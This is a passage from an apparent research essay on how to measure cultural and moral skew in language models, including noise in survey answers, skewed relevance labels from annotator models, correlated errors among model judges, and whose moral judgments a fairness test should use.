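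A model can also match a population's average answers without matching how its opinions go together. For example, people who want religion to have a larger role in society may be more likely to say that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický calculated the correlation between every pair of answers, across people or across a model's runs, then measured the distance between two sets of correlations. Human populations were 0.64 to 0.95 apart, while the models were 1.17 to 2.13 from Americans. The distance for Mistral's best result in the previous table was 1.62, so it matched Americans' average answers without combining them as Americans do.

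A test that uses each relevance label separately doesn't depend on correlations between labels. But a tester might want labels that represent, for example, the people in a population who care about family rank. If those people tend to count both birth order and kinship as relevant, labels could match the percentage for each factor and still miss that the same people chose both.

### Comparing the noise with the signal

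Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, offer a way to decide when an answer is too unstable to interpret. They gave twelve models the ten survey questions that Tao and colleagues had used to place models on a cultural map. For each model and question, they calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (seed spread + prompt spread) / spread between models,

where each spread is a standard deviation. Seed spread is how much the answer varies when the model answers the same prompt ten times with different random seeds. Prompt spread is how much it varies across 30 versions of the instructions, which combine ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "a typical person", with a neutral, friendly or combative tone. The spread between models is how much the twelve models' average answers differ. A ratio above 1 means that the noise in a model's answer exceeds the typical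 difference between models.

Excluding refusals left 117 model-question pairs, and the ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of them (42%). GPT-4o exceeded it on six of the ten questions and GPT-4o mini on only two, so the larger model was not more reliable. Changing only the prompt's tone moved Mistral 7B by as much as 2.4 units on the map, but moved Qwen2.5 3B by only 0.11. Tao and colleagues placed GPT-4o 0.20 units from Finland, but a match that close means little if a friendlier prompt can move a model several times that distance.

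The count of 49 depends on adding the two kinds of noise. Suppose the seed spread is 0.3, the prompt spread is 0.9 and the spread between models is 1.0. Addition gives a ratio of 1.2, which fails because it is above 1. If the two sources of noise are independent, the usual way to combine them is to take the root of the sum of their squares. That gives √(0.3² + 0.9²) = 0.95, which passes. Nguyen and Ahmad describe addition as conservative, and it is conservative about trusting a measurement, but it also makes failures easier to find. Recalculating their published figures with the root of the sum of squares moves about a dozen of the 49 pairs below 1 and still leaves nearly a third of all pairs above it.

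The ratio also describes a single answer. An average over many wordings is usually more stable, because some of the noise cancels out. But averaging can't remove an effect that all the wordings share, and the tester still has to decide which tones to include.

A more basic problem for studying skew is that the ratio divides noise by the spread between models, not the spread between populations. Suppose twelve models have average answers close to 8 on a ten-point scale, with a spread of 0.8 between them, and each model's noise is 1.0. The ratio is 1.25, so the measurement fails. Yet if one population's average is 8 and another's is 3, every model is clearly closer to the first. The ratio shows whether the models can be told apart. To find out whose judgments a model matches, the tester should compare the noise with the gap between populations, much as Khan and colleagues did with their figure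 of 0.114.

Refusals need separate treatment, because recording a refusal as an answer with no spread would make it look perfectly reliable. Llama 3.1 8B refused to rate homosexuality or abortion under all 30 prompts, and AceGPT, a model built for Arabic speakers, refused to rate its national pride. Rewording a question to avoid refusals can also change the result. Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT resisted the original question. The median ratio was 1.45 with that wording and 0.95 with the original.

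### A reliable direction without a reliable position

Despite this noise, the ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map under neutral prompts all landed in its self-expression half, where Tao and colleagues had also found OpenAI's models. It is much easier to establish which half a model is in than its exact position. Mistral 7B was 3.66 units inside the self-expression half. If a change of tone had moved it 2.4 units straight towards the boundary, it would have stayed in that half, but its nearest country would probably have changed. Gemma 2 2B was only 0.88 units inside, so its half is less certain.

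Political leanings also seem to keep their direction when the questions change. Röttger and colleagues found that changing a word or two in the question could move a model further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same quiz, but both models they tested stayed in the libertarian-left quarter throughout. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites work by David Rozado in which models leaned in the same political direction across several questionnaires.

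A consistent direction could still be an artifact if every version of a test shares the same flaw. Nguyen and Ahmad varied the instructions but not the order of the answers. On happiness, trust and signing petitions, three of the questions that place a respondent on the self-expression axis, the self-expressive answer comes first. A preference for first options would therefore push the models' answers in the direction Nguyen and Ahmad found. Such a preference can't be the whole explanation, because four of the models also consistently rated homosexuality 10 out of 10 for justifiability, the last option on the scale.

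A test with the opposite order provides some further evidence against that explanation. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) used 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible courses of action, one more secular or emancipative and the other more religious or obedient. The secular or emancipative option came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where an automatic check could identify it. The 20 models still chose that side between 55% and 84% of the time, although a general preference for first options would have pushed them the other way. But no people answered these scenarios, so we can't tell from the scores whether the models are more emancipative than any human population.

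A habit of agreeing with statements or choosing high numbers could also distort the results. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026), a study of 56 models, concludes that such habits explain most of the differences between models on psychological questionnaires. According to the summary by Didenko and colleagues, they account for 81–90% of the variance in models' answers, compared with 9–16% in people's. People who agree with a statement tend to disagree with its opposite, while models that scored higher on one tended to score higher on the other. However, the study also reports that the bias ran in different directions in different models, so it explains differences between models better than it explains a leaning they all share.

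GYROval's main contribution is to show which comparisons hold when conditions change. Didenko and colleagues wrote a scenario for every combination of seven themes, four roles and eight values. They also gave 11 of the models a Russian translation, and ran the English version again with a different sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. They then ranked the models under each condition. In the table, 1 means the rankings were identical.

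| What changed | Agreement between rankings | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling temperature | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Language | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Theme | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| Role | 0.69 | 0.25 |

The scores themselves moved much more. On average, models chose the secular or emancipative side about 80% of the time when judging someone else's behaviour, but 57% of the time when acting as an agent. Models at the extremes mostly kept their ranks, while some in the middle moved a long way. T-Lite, for example, ranked 19th in one role and fourth in another. A tester can therefore have some confidence that one annotator model leans further than another if the difference is large, but shouldn't quote either model's score without describing the scenarios. Testers should also request labels in the role that the test uses. If the test is about whether Robin was wrong to refuse, the annotator model should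 judge Robin's conduct too, instead of advising Robin.

Didenko and colleagues acknowledge that they used a single prompt template and one order of options. They mention a pilot study that found no substantial effect of order, but its size and results are missing from their records. They also ran each scenario at least 30 times at a temperature of zero, where the typical model repeated its answer about 99.5% of the time. Those repetitions added almost no information, and it would have been more useful to reorder the options across the same number of runs.

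### A checklist for relevance labels

A tester can apply the same precautions to relevance labels, as long as people and models get the same options. If an annotator model can answer "it depends", the people whose labels the tester compares with the model's should have that option too.

The last check in the table tests whether the measured noise could change the conclusion about skew. Suppose an annotator model calls birth order relevant in 20% of its answers overall, but in between 5% and 35% depending on the wording and order of the question. If 10% of population A and 80% of population B call it relevant, the midpoint between them is 45%, so the model is closer to A under every version of the question. If the figures were instead 15% and 30%, the midpoint would be 22.5%, and the model could be closer to A or B depending on the version.

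| Check | What to do | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase | Use several wordings and tones, including a reversed question such as "Is birth order beside the point?" | The model says yes to both the question and its reverse |
| Reorder | Put "relevant" first in half of the runs | The label changes with the order |
| Allow "it depends" | Offer it as an answer, and ask what the label depends on | A label from a forced choice disappears |
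| Repeat | Collect about 100 answers at an ordinary sampling temperature, spread across the wordings and orders | The percentage keeps moving as more answers come in |
| Record refusals | Count them separately for each feature | Refusals are concentrated on contested features |
| Compare with populations | Set the spread of the model's answers against the gap between the populations' answers | The model's closest population changes with the wording |

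## How a skewed label changes the test result

When an annotator model wrongly labels a feature irrelevant, the test counts correct changes of verdict as failures. Suppose a share c of the pairs turns on contested features, all of which the annotator model has labelled irrelevant. If a tested model changes its verdict on a proportion a of the agreed pairs and a proportion b of the contested ones, then

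measured failure rate = (1 − c)a + cb.

A test might contain 200 pairs about Robin's refusal to house an ageing mother. In 160 of them, the agreed pairs, only something like the weather differs. In the other 40, Robin is the eldest child in one version and the middle child in the other, so c is 0.2. Model 1 changes its verdict on 5% of the agreed pairs and 60% of the birth-order pairs, while Model 2 changes its verdict on 5% of both.

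Population B holds the eldest child responsible, so for B it is an error not to change the verdict on the birth-order pairs. The error rate is therefore (1 − c)a + c(1 − b).

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes on the 160 agreed pairs | 8 | 8 |
| Changes on the 40 birth-order pairs | 24 | 2 |
| Failures by the annotator's labels | 32 (16%) | 10 (5%) |
| Errors by B's labels | 24 (12%) | 46 (23%) |

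Model 2 scores much better than Model 1 on the test, but by B's labels it makes nearly twice as many errors. The difference between a model's two scores is c(1 − 2b), so a model scores better on the test than under B's labels whenever it changes on fewer than half of the contested pairs.

The ranking reverses if c times the difference between the models in b is larger than (1 − c) times the difference in a. Here both models have the same a, so any difference in b reverses the ranking. If Model 1 had instead changed its verdict on 20% of the agreed pairs, it would have done worse than the other model by both sets of labels. It would have had 56 failures to the other model's 10 by the annotator's labels, and 48 errors to 46 by B's labels.

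A tester can't detect the problem from the total alone, because a model that changed its verdict on 16% of every kind of pair would also score 16%. Reporting failures separately for each feature would reveal the problem. Few tests, MORPH-1K included, give enough information to estimate c.

### What the calculation assumes

The rescoring assumes that B thinks the feature should change the verdict, but B can call a feature relevant without thinking so. In the kinship pair with Robin as the eldest, for example, B considers kinship relevant but answers "wrong" to both versions. If a model changed its verdict there, that would be an error by B's standards too. The tester therefore needs B's verdicts on both versions as well as B's relevance labels.

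The verdict must also change in the direction B thinks is right. A model that excused the eldest child and condemned the middle one would have changed its verdict, but B would disagree with both answers. If a quarter of Model 1's 24 changes went in the wrong direction, its errors would rise from 24 to 30. A directional test, which specifies in advance how the verdict should change, would catch these cases.

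B is also unlikely to be unanimous. If only 70% of its members thought birth order should change the verdict, a randomly chosen member would on average find about 26 errors in Model 1 and 35 in Model 2. At 50% the models would tie at 28, so in this example the ranking reverses once more than half of B disagrees with the annotator's label.

Finally, the two versions must differ only in the intended feature. *FairLay-ML* (2024) examined tests of decision software that changed a person's recorded sex but left related details such as "husband" unchanged. These tests had a false positive rate of 20.4% and a false negative rate of 27.5%, and correct relevance labels would not have prevented those errors.

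### Features that the test leaves out

An annotator model can also make the opposite error and label a feature relevant when the target population thinks it isn't. The tester then leaves that feature out, so the test misses any unfair sensitivity to it.

Suppose the annotator model labels Robin's sex as morally relevant, but the target population considers it irrelevant. Because of that label, the tester discards 40 pairs that differ only in whether Robin is a son or a daughter. Model 2 would have changed its verdict on 24 of them. The published failure rate is 5% (10 of 200 pairs), but with the discarded pairs included it would have been 14% (34 of 240).

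This error is harder to find than the first. Anyone who reads the failed birth-order pairs might notice that the model's answers were reasonable, but pairs left out of the test can't be reviewed this way. A tester should therefore keep the rejected changes and ask people from the target population to check a sample of them.

### Tests that penalize correct distinctions

Fairness researchers have known about the first error for some time, because many fairness tests are invariance tests that change a person's race, sex or religion. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) pointed out that software for detecting abusive comments shouldn't have to score "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" alike, since often only the first is an insult. It added that such differences depend on the cultural sensitivities of the people using the software. *Shortcomings of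 Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification* (2020) objected more generally that a rule against any influence of a protected attribute cannot separate wrongful from permissible discrimination.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) found in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that 32 of 37 fairness benchmarks for language models treated ignoring group differences as the ideal. One of the 32 implied that a person should be equally willing to date people of any age or gender.

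Wang and colleagues then built eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of each set the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. Four sets are about facts, including American law. For example, a synagogue hiring an executive director may restrict its search to Reform Jews. The other four are about values, such as whether a Lakota tribal member or a white American should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume contest. There are two measures:

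difference awareness = correct distinctions / questions that call for one

contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + unwarranted ones)

Random guessing scores one third on each measure. Suppose we apply these measures to Robin's case, with B's labels as the answer key, and assume that every change on a birth-order pair is in the right direction. Model 1 then scores 24/40 = 0.60 and 24/32 = 0.75. Model 2, which did better on the invariance test, scores 0.05 and 0.20.

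Real models showed a similar contrast. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two established fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new measures. Across ten models, the more capable ones had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Telling models to avoid bias lowered their difference awareness in nearly every case. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would deny it when told to be fair.

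These results show that a model can score well on an equal-treatment test and still fail to make distinctions. But the labels on the value questions are also contested. In one set, the answer labeled correct is that there should be a greater effort to recruit Black management analysts, which many Americans would reject. Wang and colleagues accept that users may prefer other values, and say that half of their sets are specific to the United States and the rest probably reflect Western norms. Population B would have no more reason to accept their labels than an annotator model's labels.

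The scores are also less reliable than one would expect from 16,000 questions. The legal set consists of 66 scenarios and the cultural appropriation set of 67, each reworded many times. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) tested a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with 22 versions of the prompt. On one set, the model's difference awareness score ranged from 0.015 to 0.444 depending on the prompt.

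Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, offer another explanation for the low scores. They suggest that models can recognize relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is simpler. They had ten models decide whether group membership should matter before answering, and this method gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set.

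The first step amounts to requesting a relevance label. Half of the questions call for a distinction, so an accurate annotator would mark group membership as relevant 50% of the time. The table shows how often some of the models did so on the four sets about values.

| Model | Harmful assumptions | Harmful phrases | Affirmative action | Cultural appropriation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 99% | 100% | 99% |
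| GLM-5.1 | 87% | 100% | 68% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26% | 99% | 38% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28% | 33% | 97% | 11% |

GPT-5.6 Luna called group membership relevant in 97% of the affirmative action questions, and at least 47% of the questions were wrongly labeled this way, according to the benchmark's answer key. On cultural appropriation, it wrongly called group membership irrelevant in at least 39% of the questions. Using a single annotator model can therefore produce false failures on one topic and leave gaps in the test on another. The exact figures may depend partly on the prompt, which made models choose between principles called "liberty" and "difference" without explaining their choice. Plainer wording might produce better labels.

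A model's labels also don't reliably predict its verdicts. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues replaced the models' labels with correct or deliberately wrong ones, the final answers hardly changed on two of the four sets. So a tester can't assume a model that calls birth order relevant will consider it when judging Robin.

Training can improve the labels, at least when measured against the answer key. *DART* (2026) trained Llama 3 8B to classify whether differential treatment was warranted. The model's accuracy on questions that called for equal treatment rose from 11.3% to 72.6%.

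Another option is to give annotators a third label. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, used one model to write 2,582 pairs of requests that differed only in race or sex, and GPT-5.6 Sol to label them under a policy written with domain experts. It labelled 1,737 pairs "invariant" (such as a request for cooking instructions) and 379 "dependent" (such as a request for notable female or male filmmakers). The other 466 were "agnostic", meaning that it was acceptable to treat the two requests either alike or differently, as with advice before a blind date. An invariance test that included both the invariant and the agnostic pairs would have been 21% agnostic, close to the 20% in Robin's case. Agnostic pairs are not quite the same as contested features, though, because a single model assigned the labels.

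Demir and colleagues used the invariant pairs to train a model to answer both versions alike. When labels guide training, a skew in them not only distorts the score but also teaches the model to stop making distinctions that some populations think are right. The researchers acknowledge that their labels encode contestable claims, and they withhold their scoring rubrics to avoid presenting the labels as ground truth. Their motive is reasonable, but withholding the rubrics makes the labels harder to audit.

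### Annotators that share a skew

Testers might hope to reduce labelling errors by having several annotator models vote. Suppose three models each mislabel 20% of features. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when at least two of them err, which has a probability of

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104.

So the error rate falls from 20% to 10.4%, and with nine such models it would be about 2%. But if the models all err on the same features, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time. Three annotators that consider birth order irrelevant would unanimously mislabel the same 40 of Robin's pairs, and a tester could mistake their agreement for strong evidence.

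Real models seem to share many of their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how the sentences in 1,000 pairs were logically related, with the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and r = 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 votes. Its majority was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% if the errors had been independent, and no better than the best single model. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9% of the pairs. Adding more models of the same kind would never bring the panel above 1/r, or about 2.6 votes.

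Changing the mix of models gives only limited protection against shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten model judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and reports that varying the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a multiple-choice exam. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies, so replacing every annotator with a more accurate model could make the panel less diverse.

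Models can also make the same mistakes on questions about a particular country. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was less accurate than the best single model (84.3% against 90.5%).

Unlike these tasks, relevance labels often have no accepted answers. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 26 models and about 250 people for a similar kind of judgment: what quantities were legally reasonable in 25 situations. The models' answers usually varied much less than people's. The models' median answer for how long a government could detain an immigrant before deportation was 90 days, while people's was 10. Across all the questions, every model family's answers were closer to those of white, male, older and more educated respondents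 than to those of others. The differences were modest, but they all went in the same direction, so a vote among the models would not cancel them out.

The closest evidence on relevance comes from *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, in which Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) asked people and models to judge 500 short moral cases and, for some kinds of case, to choose their reasons from a list. Three leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each matched the human majority's verdict about 88% of the time. But when the models judged an everyday act wrong, the principles they cited overlapped more with one another's than with people's. Overlap is the number of principles two judges both cited, divided by the number that at least one of them cited.

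| Comparison | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| One leading model with another | 0.687 |
| One person with another | 0.420 |
| People with models | 0.350 |

In another part of the study, people and models judged whether an excuse was reasonable and why. In one case, someone refuses to walk the dog because "I walked him yesterday". People most often classified excuses as "irrelevant" to the duty (37.9% of their choices), while the leading models most often chose "morally wrong" (57.0%). Respondents could pick only one category, so a model that chose "morally wrong" might also have judged the excuse irrelevant. The study is good evidence that leading models share a view of what matters. But its human sample was five annotators with a broadly Central European background, so it is weak evidence about which populations differ from that view.

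Using an annotator from the tested model's own family makes the problem even harder to detect. If both models ignore birth order, the annotator labels it irrelevant and the tested model passes, as Model 2 did, while a model from another family that responds to birth order, like Model 1, fails.

*Play Favorites* (2025) reports that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. But Kim and colleagues found that coming from the same company raised two models' agreement on wrong answers by only two to seven percentage points in their two exam datasets. Using an annotator model from another company is therefore a sensible precaution, but it removes only a small part of the shared error.

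### When the skew matters less

Wrong labels can change a ranking, but they do not always do so. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), removing mislabelled images left one standard ranking of 34 image classifiers unchanged, but comparing the classifiers on only those images changed the order drastically. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that, for 16 systems that turn questions into database queries, correcting the labels changed their rank by an average of five places, and one went from 14th to fifth.

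The formula suggests why results differ. If all the tested models have similar values of b, correcting the labels changes their scores by similar amounts and leaves the ranking mostly intact. This could easily happen in a moral test, because the models may share a skew with one another and with the annotator. The ranking would then be fairly reliable, but every score would be too good. If every model changed its verdict on 5% of the agreed pairs and 5% of the birth-order pairs, each model's measured error rate would be 5%, while B would put it at 23%.

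Skew does no harm when nobody in the target population would contest the labels. A test that adds a comma, corrects a typing error or replaces "started" with "began" has no contested pairs if the meaning stays the same. Then c is zero, the measured failure rate is a, and any annotator model that recognizes such changes as irrelevant will produce the same score.

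## Deciding whose relevance judgments a test should carry

When some of a test's pairs depend on contested features, the tester must choose whose labels to use in scoring them. The rescoring of Robin's case used population B's labels as the answer key, but the same calculation works with A's. The choice is partly a moral question about whether birth order matters and partly a political question about who is entitled to decide.

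Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, describe two kinds of reason to accept a moral judgment one disagrees with. A moral-epistemic reason is that the judgment is likely to be correct, which is why patients accept a surgeon's opinion over their own. A political reason is that the judgment came from a legitimate procedure, which is why voters accept an election their candidate lost. A tester who wants other people to accept a set of labels needs at least one of these.

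### Why a survey can't settle what is relevant

If 80% of a population say that birth order should affect the verdict on Robin, a tester learns what they believe. To conclude that birth order is relevant, the tester must also assume that most people in this population are right about such things. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues make a similar point with mathematics. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would also reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller.

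Condorcet's jury theorem could supply the missing premise only if we knew that each person was independently right more than half the time. In that case, a majority is more likely to be right than any one person, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. With a probability of 0.6, a majority of 101 people is right about 98% of the time. But with a probability of 0.4, it is right only about 2% of the time, and surveying more people makes it even less likely to be right. Schuster and Kilov point out that developers of face recognition can find out which case applies by testing the system on photographs of known people. Nobody has an independent way to check whether birth order matters. Coherence, the standard in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, doesn't help either, because A's and B's views are both coherent.

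A survey can support the more limited claim that a model fails by population B's labels. That claim is factual and doesn't depend on whether B is right. A tester who doesn't name the population is still using somebody's labels, often the annotator model's, and readers will probably take the failure rate as a count of moral mistakes. If the tester names the population, readers can rescore the test by other labels, as with the two models in Robin's case.

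Haas and colleagues' roadmap for testing moral competence, published in *Nature* in 2026, faces the same problem. They define competence as producing appropriate answers on the basis of morally relevant considerations, so a test of it has to specify which considerations are relevant. The UAB Reporter (2026), which interviewed co-author Joshua May, gives easy examples. Deceiving a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, while whether it happens on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. Haas and colleagues recommend substituting many such details, both relevant and irrelevant, into each test question.

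They also recognize that morality varies between cultures, which they call the problem of pluralism, and suggest that the world may need an international effort to develop "culturally specific evaluations of moral competence". Developers would then have to specify each test's population, which would improve on most current tests. They would still have to decide whose labels to use when people within a culture disagree.

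### The people the system will judge or advise

If a model advises families in a town where most people share B's views, testing it against A's labels could lead its developer to train it to give advice that most of its users consider wrong. Using labels from the town's residents avoids this problem.

There is also an argument from legitimacy. Schuster and Kilov note that when one driver protects a passenger at a pedestrian's expense, the harm is a single incident, but when every self-driving car does so, the risk to pedestrians becomes part of the transport system. People who live under what amounts to a policy have a claim to some say in it. This includes the people a system judges, such as Robin, as well as those who consult it, as Robin's sister might.

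Using the majority's judgments is risky because the majority may count caste or sex as relevant. Suppose most people in the town think a daughter with a spare room must take in her mother but a son need not. If the tester adopts the majority's label, the test will no longer penalize a model for condemning daughters who refuse while excusing sons who refuse, even though those daughters are among the people the model will judge.

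Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, suggest a way to make this trade-off explicit. In what they call a jury-pluralistic benchmark, each member of a chosen jury rates the options separately, and a published formula combines the ratings. One family of formulas is

w = ((1/n) × Σ u^(1 − α))^(1/(1 − α)),

where n is the number of jurors, u is each juror's rating and α sets how much the formula favours the least satisfied jurors. When α is 0, w is the ordinary average. When α is 1, the geometric mean takes the formula's place, and as α grows, w approaches the lowest rating. Suppose a jury of ten rates two possible labels for Robin's sex.

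| Label | Rating by eight jurors | Rating by two jurors | Average (α = 0) | Geometric mean (α = 1) | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Irrelevant | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The majority's preferred label scores higher on the average but lower on the other two measures. Picking α is still a moral choice, and the formula assumes that one person's 0.9 means the same as another's. But a reader can see which α the tester chose and try a different value. A simpler option is to use the population's labels except where they conflict with a published rule, such as a ban on sex discrimination, and report the score with and without the exceptions.

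A tester who runs an inclusive survey can say that the labels represent a population, but not that the population authorized them. Schuster and Kilov argue that collecting moral judgments to train a system lacks democratic legitimacy, because the participants don't deliberate and can't know what policy their answers will produce. They contrast this with a referendum on whether a history of substance abuse should affect a patient's place on a transplant list. A survey of relevance labels falls between the two. Someone who answers "Should birth order affect the verdict?" knows what is being asked and can see the result, but hasn't debated the question with anyone or agreed that a survey should decide it.

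The tester must also decide what to expect of a model when the population is split. Suppose 60% of B would change their verdict if Robin were the middle child. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pluralism, and each suggests a different standard:

- A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives answers in the same proportions as the population, so it would change its verdict in about 60% of runs. This is suitable for simulating a survey. It is less suitable for advising a family, since two of Robin's siblings could ask the same question and get opposite answers by chance.
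- A *steerably pluralistic* model reflects a particular perspective on request, so it would change its verdict when asked to judge by the majority's norms. Someone still has to decide which perspectives it may adopt.
- An *Overton-pluralistic* model presents every reasonable answer, so it would explain both views of birth order. It needs room to do this, and a test that accepts only "wrong" or "not wrong" doesn't provide any.

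### Experts in ethics or law

The philosopher Peter Singer has argued that people who know moral concepts and arguments well, and have time to think, should reach sound conclusions more often than others. Experts are also used to giving reasons. If an ethicist labels kinship irrelevant to Robin's promise and explains why, a reader can dispute the explanation, which a survey percentage doesn't provide.

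But moral experts disagree, and it is hard to tell which of them to believe. Schuster and Kilov observe that a biopsy can settle a disagreement between two dermatologists about a mole, but that ethics has no equivalent test. They describe MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist's judgments of how much each possible response to a case served or violated four duties, including justice and respect for autonomy. The program needed one definitive answer per case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, and its consistency came from representing a single person.

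Experts may agree only because they have similar backgrounds. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) used a panel of 18 ethics experts: 13 academics from well-known American and European universities, four pastors and a rabbi. The panel was reasonable for judging advice from an American newspaper column, but would be a poor source of labels for a test in Owerri or Jaipur. A tester also can't assume that the public will prefer experts' answers, since the assessors in Kilov, Hendy and colleagues' study rated professional philosophers' answers no better than lay ones.

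A tester can reduce the problem by recruiting experts from several traditions and treating their disagreements as information. If a Confucian scholar and a liberal philosopher agree that the weather is irrelevant but disagree about birth order, the tester learns that birth order is contested and can publish both arguments alongside the label. Legal experts are best consulted on the narrower question of what the law of a particular place forbids decision-makers to consider.

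### Law and human-rights instruments

Anti-discrimination laws already list features that certain decision-makers must not hold against people. The lists are public, and citizens can campaign to change them. Some also result from the kind of discussion that Schuster and Kilov find missing from crowdsourcing. For example, in its *Second reading speech for Workplace Fairness Legislation Bill*, Singapore's Ministry of Manpower reported more than 70 meetings with over 2,000 people, including unions, employers and community groups.

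In the same speech, the ministry noted that protected characteristics differ by country. The table compares four texts: the U.S. Code's *Unlawful employment practices*, from Title VII of the Civil Rights Act; Article 21 of the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights (2016); Article 15 of the *Constitution of India 1949, as amended to 2023*, as published by UN Women; and Singapore's *Workplace Fairness Act 2025*, with characteristics taken from a legal summary on Mondaq.

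| Feature | US Title VII | EU Charter | India, Article 15 | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caste | Not listed | Not listed | Listed | Not listed |
| Sexual orientation | Read into "sex" | Listed | Not listed | Excluded from "sex" |
| Political opinion | Not listed | Listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Age | Not listed | Listed | Not listed | Listed |
| Caregiving responsibilities | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Listed |

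The word "sex" can cover different characteristics in different laws. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, in *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964* (2024), described it as including sexual orientation and gender identity, while Singapore's Workplace Fairness Act leaves both out. Tanne (2026), in *The Promise and Pitfalls of the Workplace Fairness Act 2025*, treats that omission as one of three features of the Act with important social consequences.

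A trait missing from one of these lists may still be protected. The EU's list is open, since it bans discrimination on "any ground such as" those it mentions, and a claim about caste might succeed under "social origin" or "birth". The United States protects older workers through a separate law. The texts also differ in scope. The American and Singaporean ones cover employment, while India's mainly bans discrimination by the state and in access to public places.

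The law can be unclear within one country too. In the UK, the *Equality Act 2010* originally gave ministers the power to make caste an aspect of race. This power became a duty in 2013, and the government later announced it would repeal the provision (Ford, 2018, *The Long and Winding Road of Caste Legislation in the UK*). According to Humanists UK's campaign page *Caste discrimination*, updated in April 2026, the government has neither repealed the duty nor carried it out. In a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Castes* (2025), a minister said that victims can already bring a claim if they show that their caste is related to their ethnic origin, and that the government was considering whether this was enough. A tester using British law would therefore have to label caste "protected if linked to ethnic origin", which is hard to reduce to a yes or no.

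A more serious problem is that a protected feature may still be morally relevant. For example, the article of India's constitution that forbids sex discrimination by the state also allows special provision for women and children. These laws are also little help with private dilemmas like Robin's, since none of the four lists includes birth order or closeness of kinship. Law is most useful as a source of labels when the tested system makes decisions that the law already governs, such as hiring, and when the tester specifies the jurisdiction and the date.

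### Only features that every sampled population calls irrelevant

A tester can avoid most disputes by keeping only the features that every population in the sample calls irrelevant. Sorensen and colleagues similarly call an answer correct if it can be conclusively verified or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would accept it. They call an answer merely reasonable if the evidence for it is inconclusive or if a significant part of the population would accept it. By these definitions, "irrelevant" is a correct label for the weather but only a reasonable one for birth order.

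The resulting test is weak because it leaves out kinship, birth order and every other feature on which a skewed model would differ from the people it advises. A model could get a perfect score and still apply one population's norms to everyone. The test also gets weaker as the tester samples more populations, since each new one can only remove features.

Some of those removals will happen by chance. Suppose a feature is kept only if at least 90% of respondents in each population call it irrelevant, and the true figure is 92% in every population. In a sample of 100 people, the figure will fall below 90% about 18% of the time. With ten populations, the feature will wrongly fail in at least one of them about 85% of the time. A tester should therefore use larger samples, or drop a feature only when the data clearly show that the true figure is below the threshold.

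A weak test can still catch serious faults. Schuster and Kilov cite the published failures of Delphi, a model built to make moral judgments. Delphi called torturing a cat in secret cruel, but said torturing a cat was "okay" if others don't see it. No population is likely to think the difference between those phrases matters. The emotionally neutral stories that changed Llama 3.2 3B's answers are another example. Such a test is therefore good for finding out whether a model is reliable at all. The tester can also keep the information from contested pairs without declaring anyone wrong, by reporting how models respond to them but leaving them out of the score.

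### The model's own judgment

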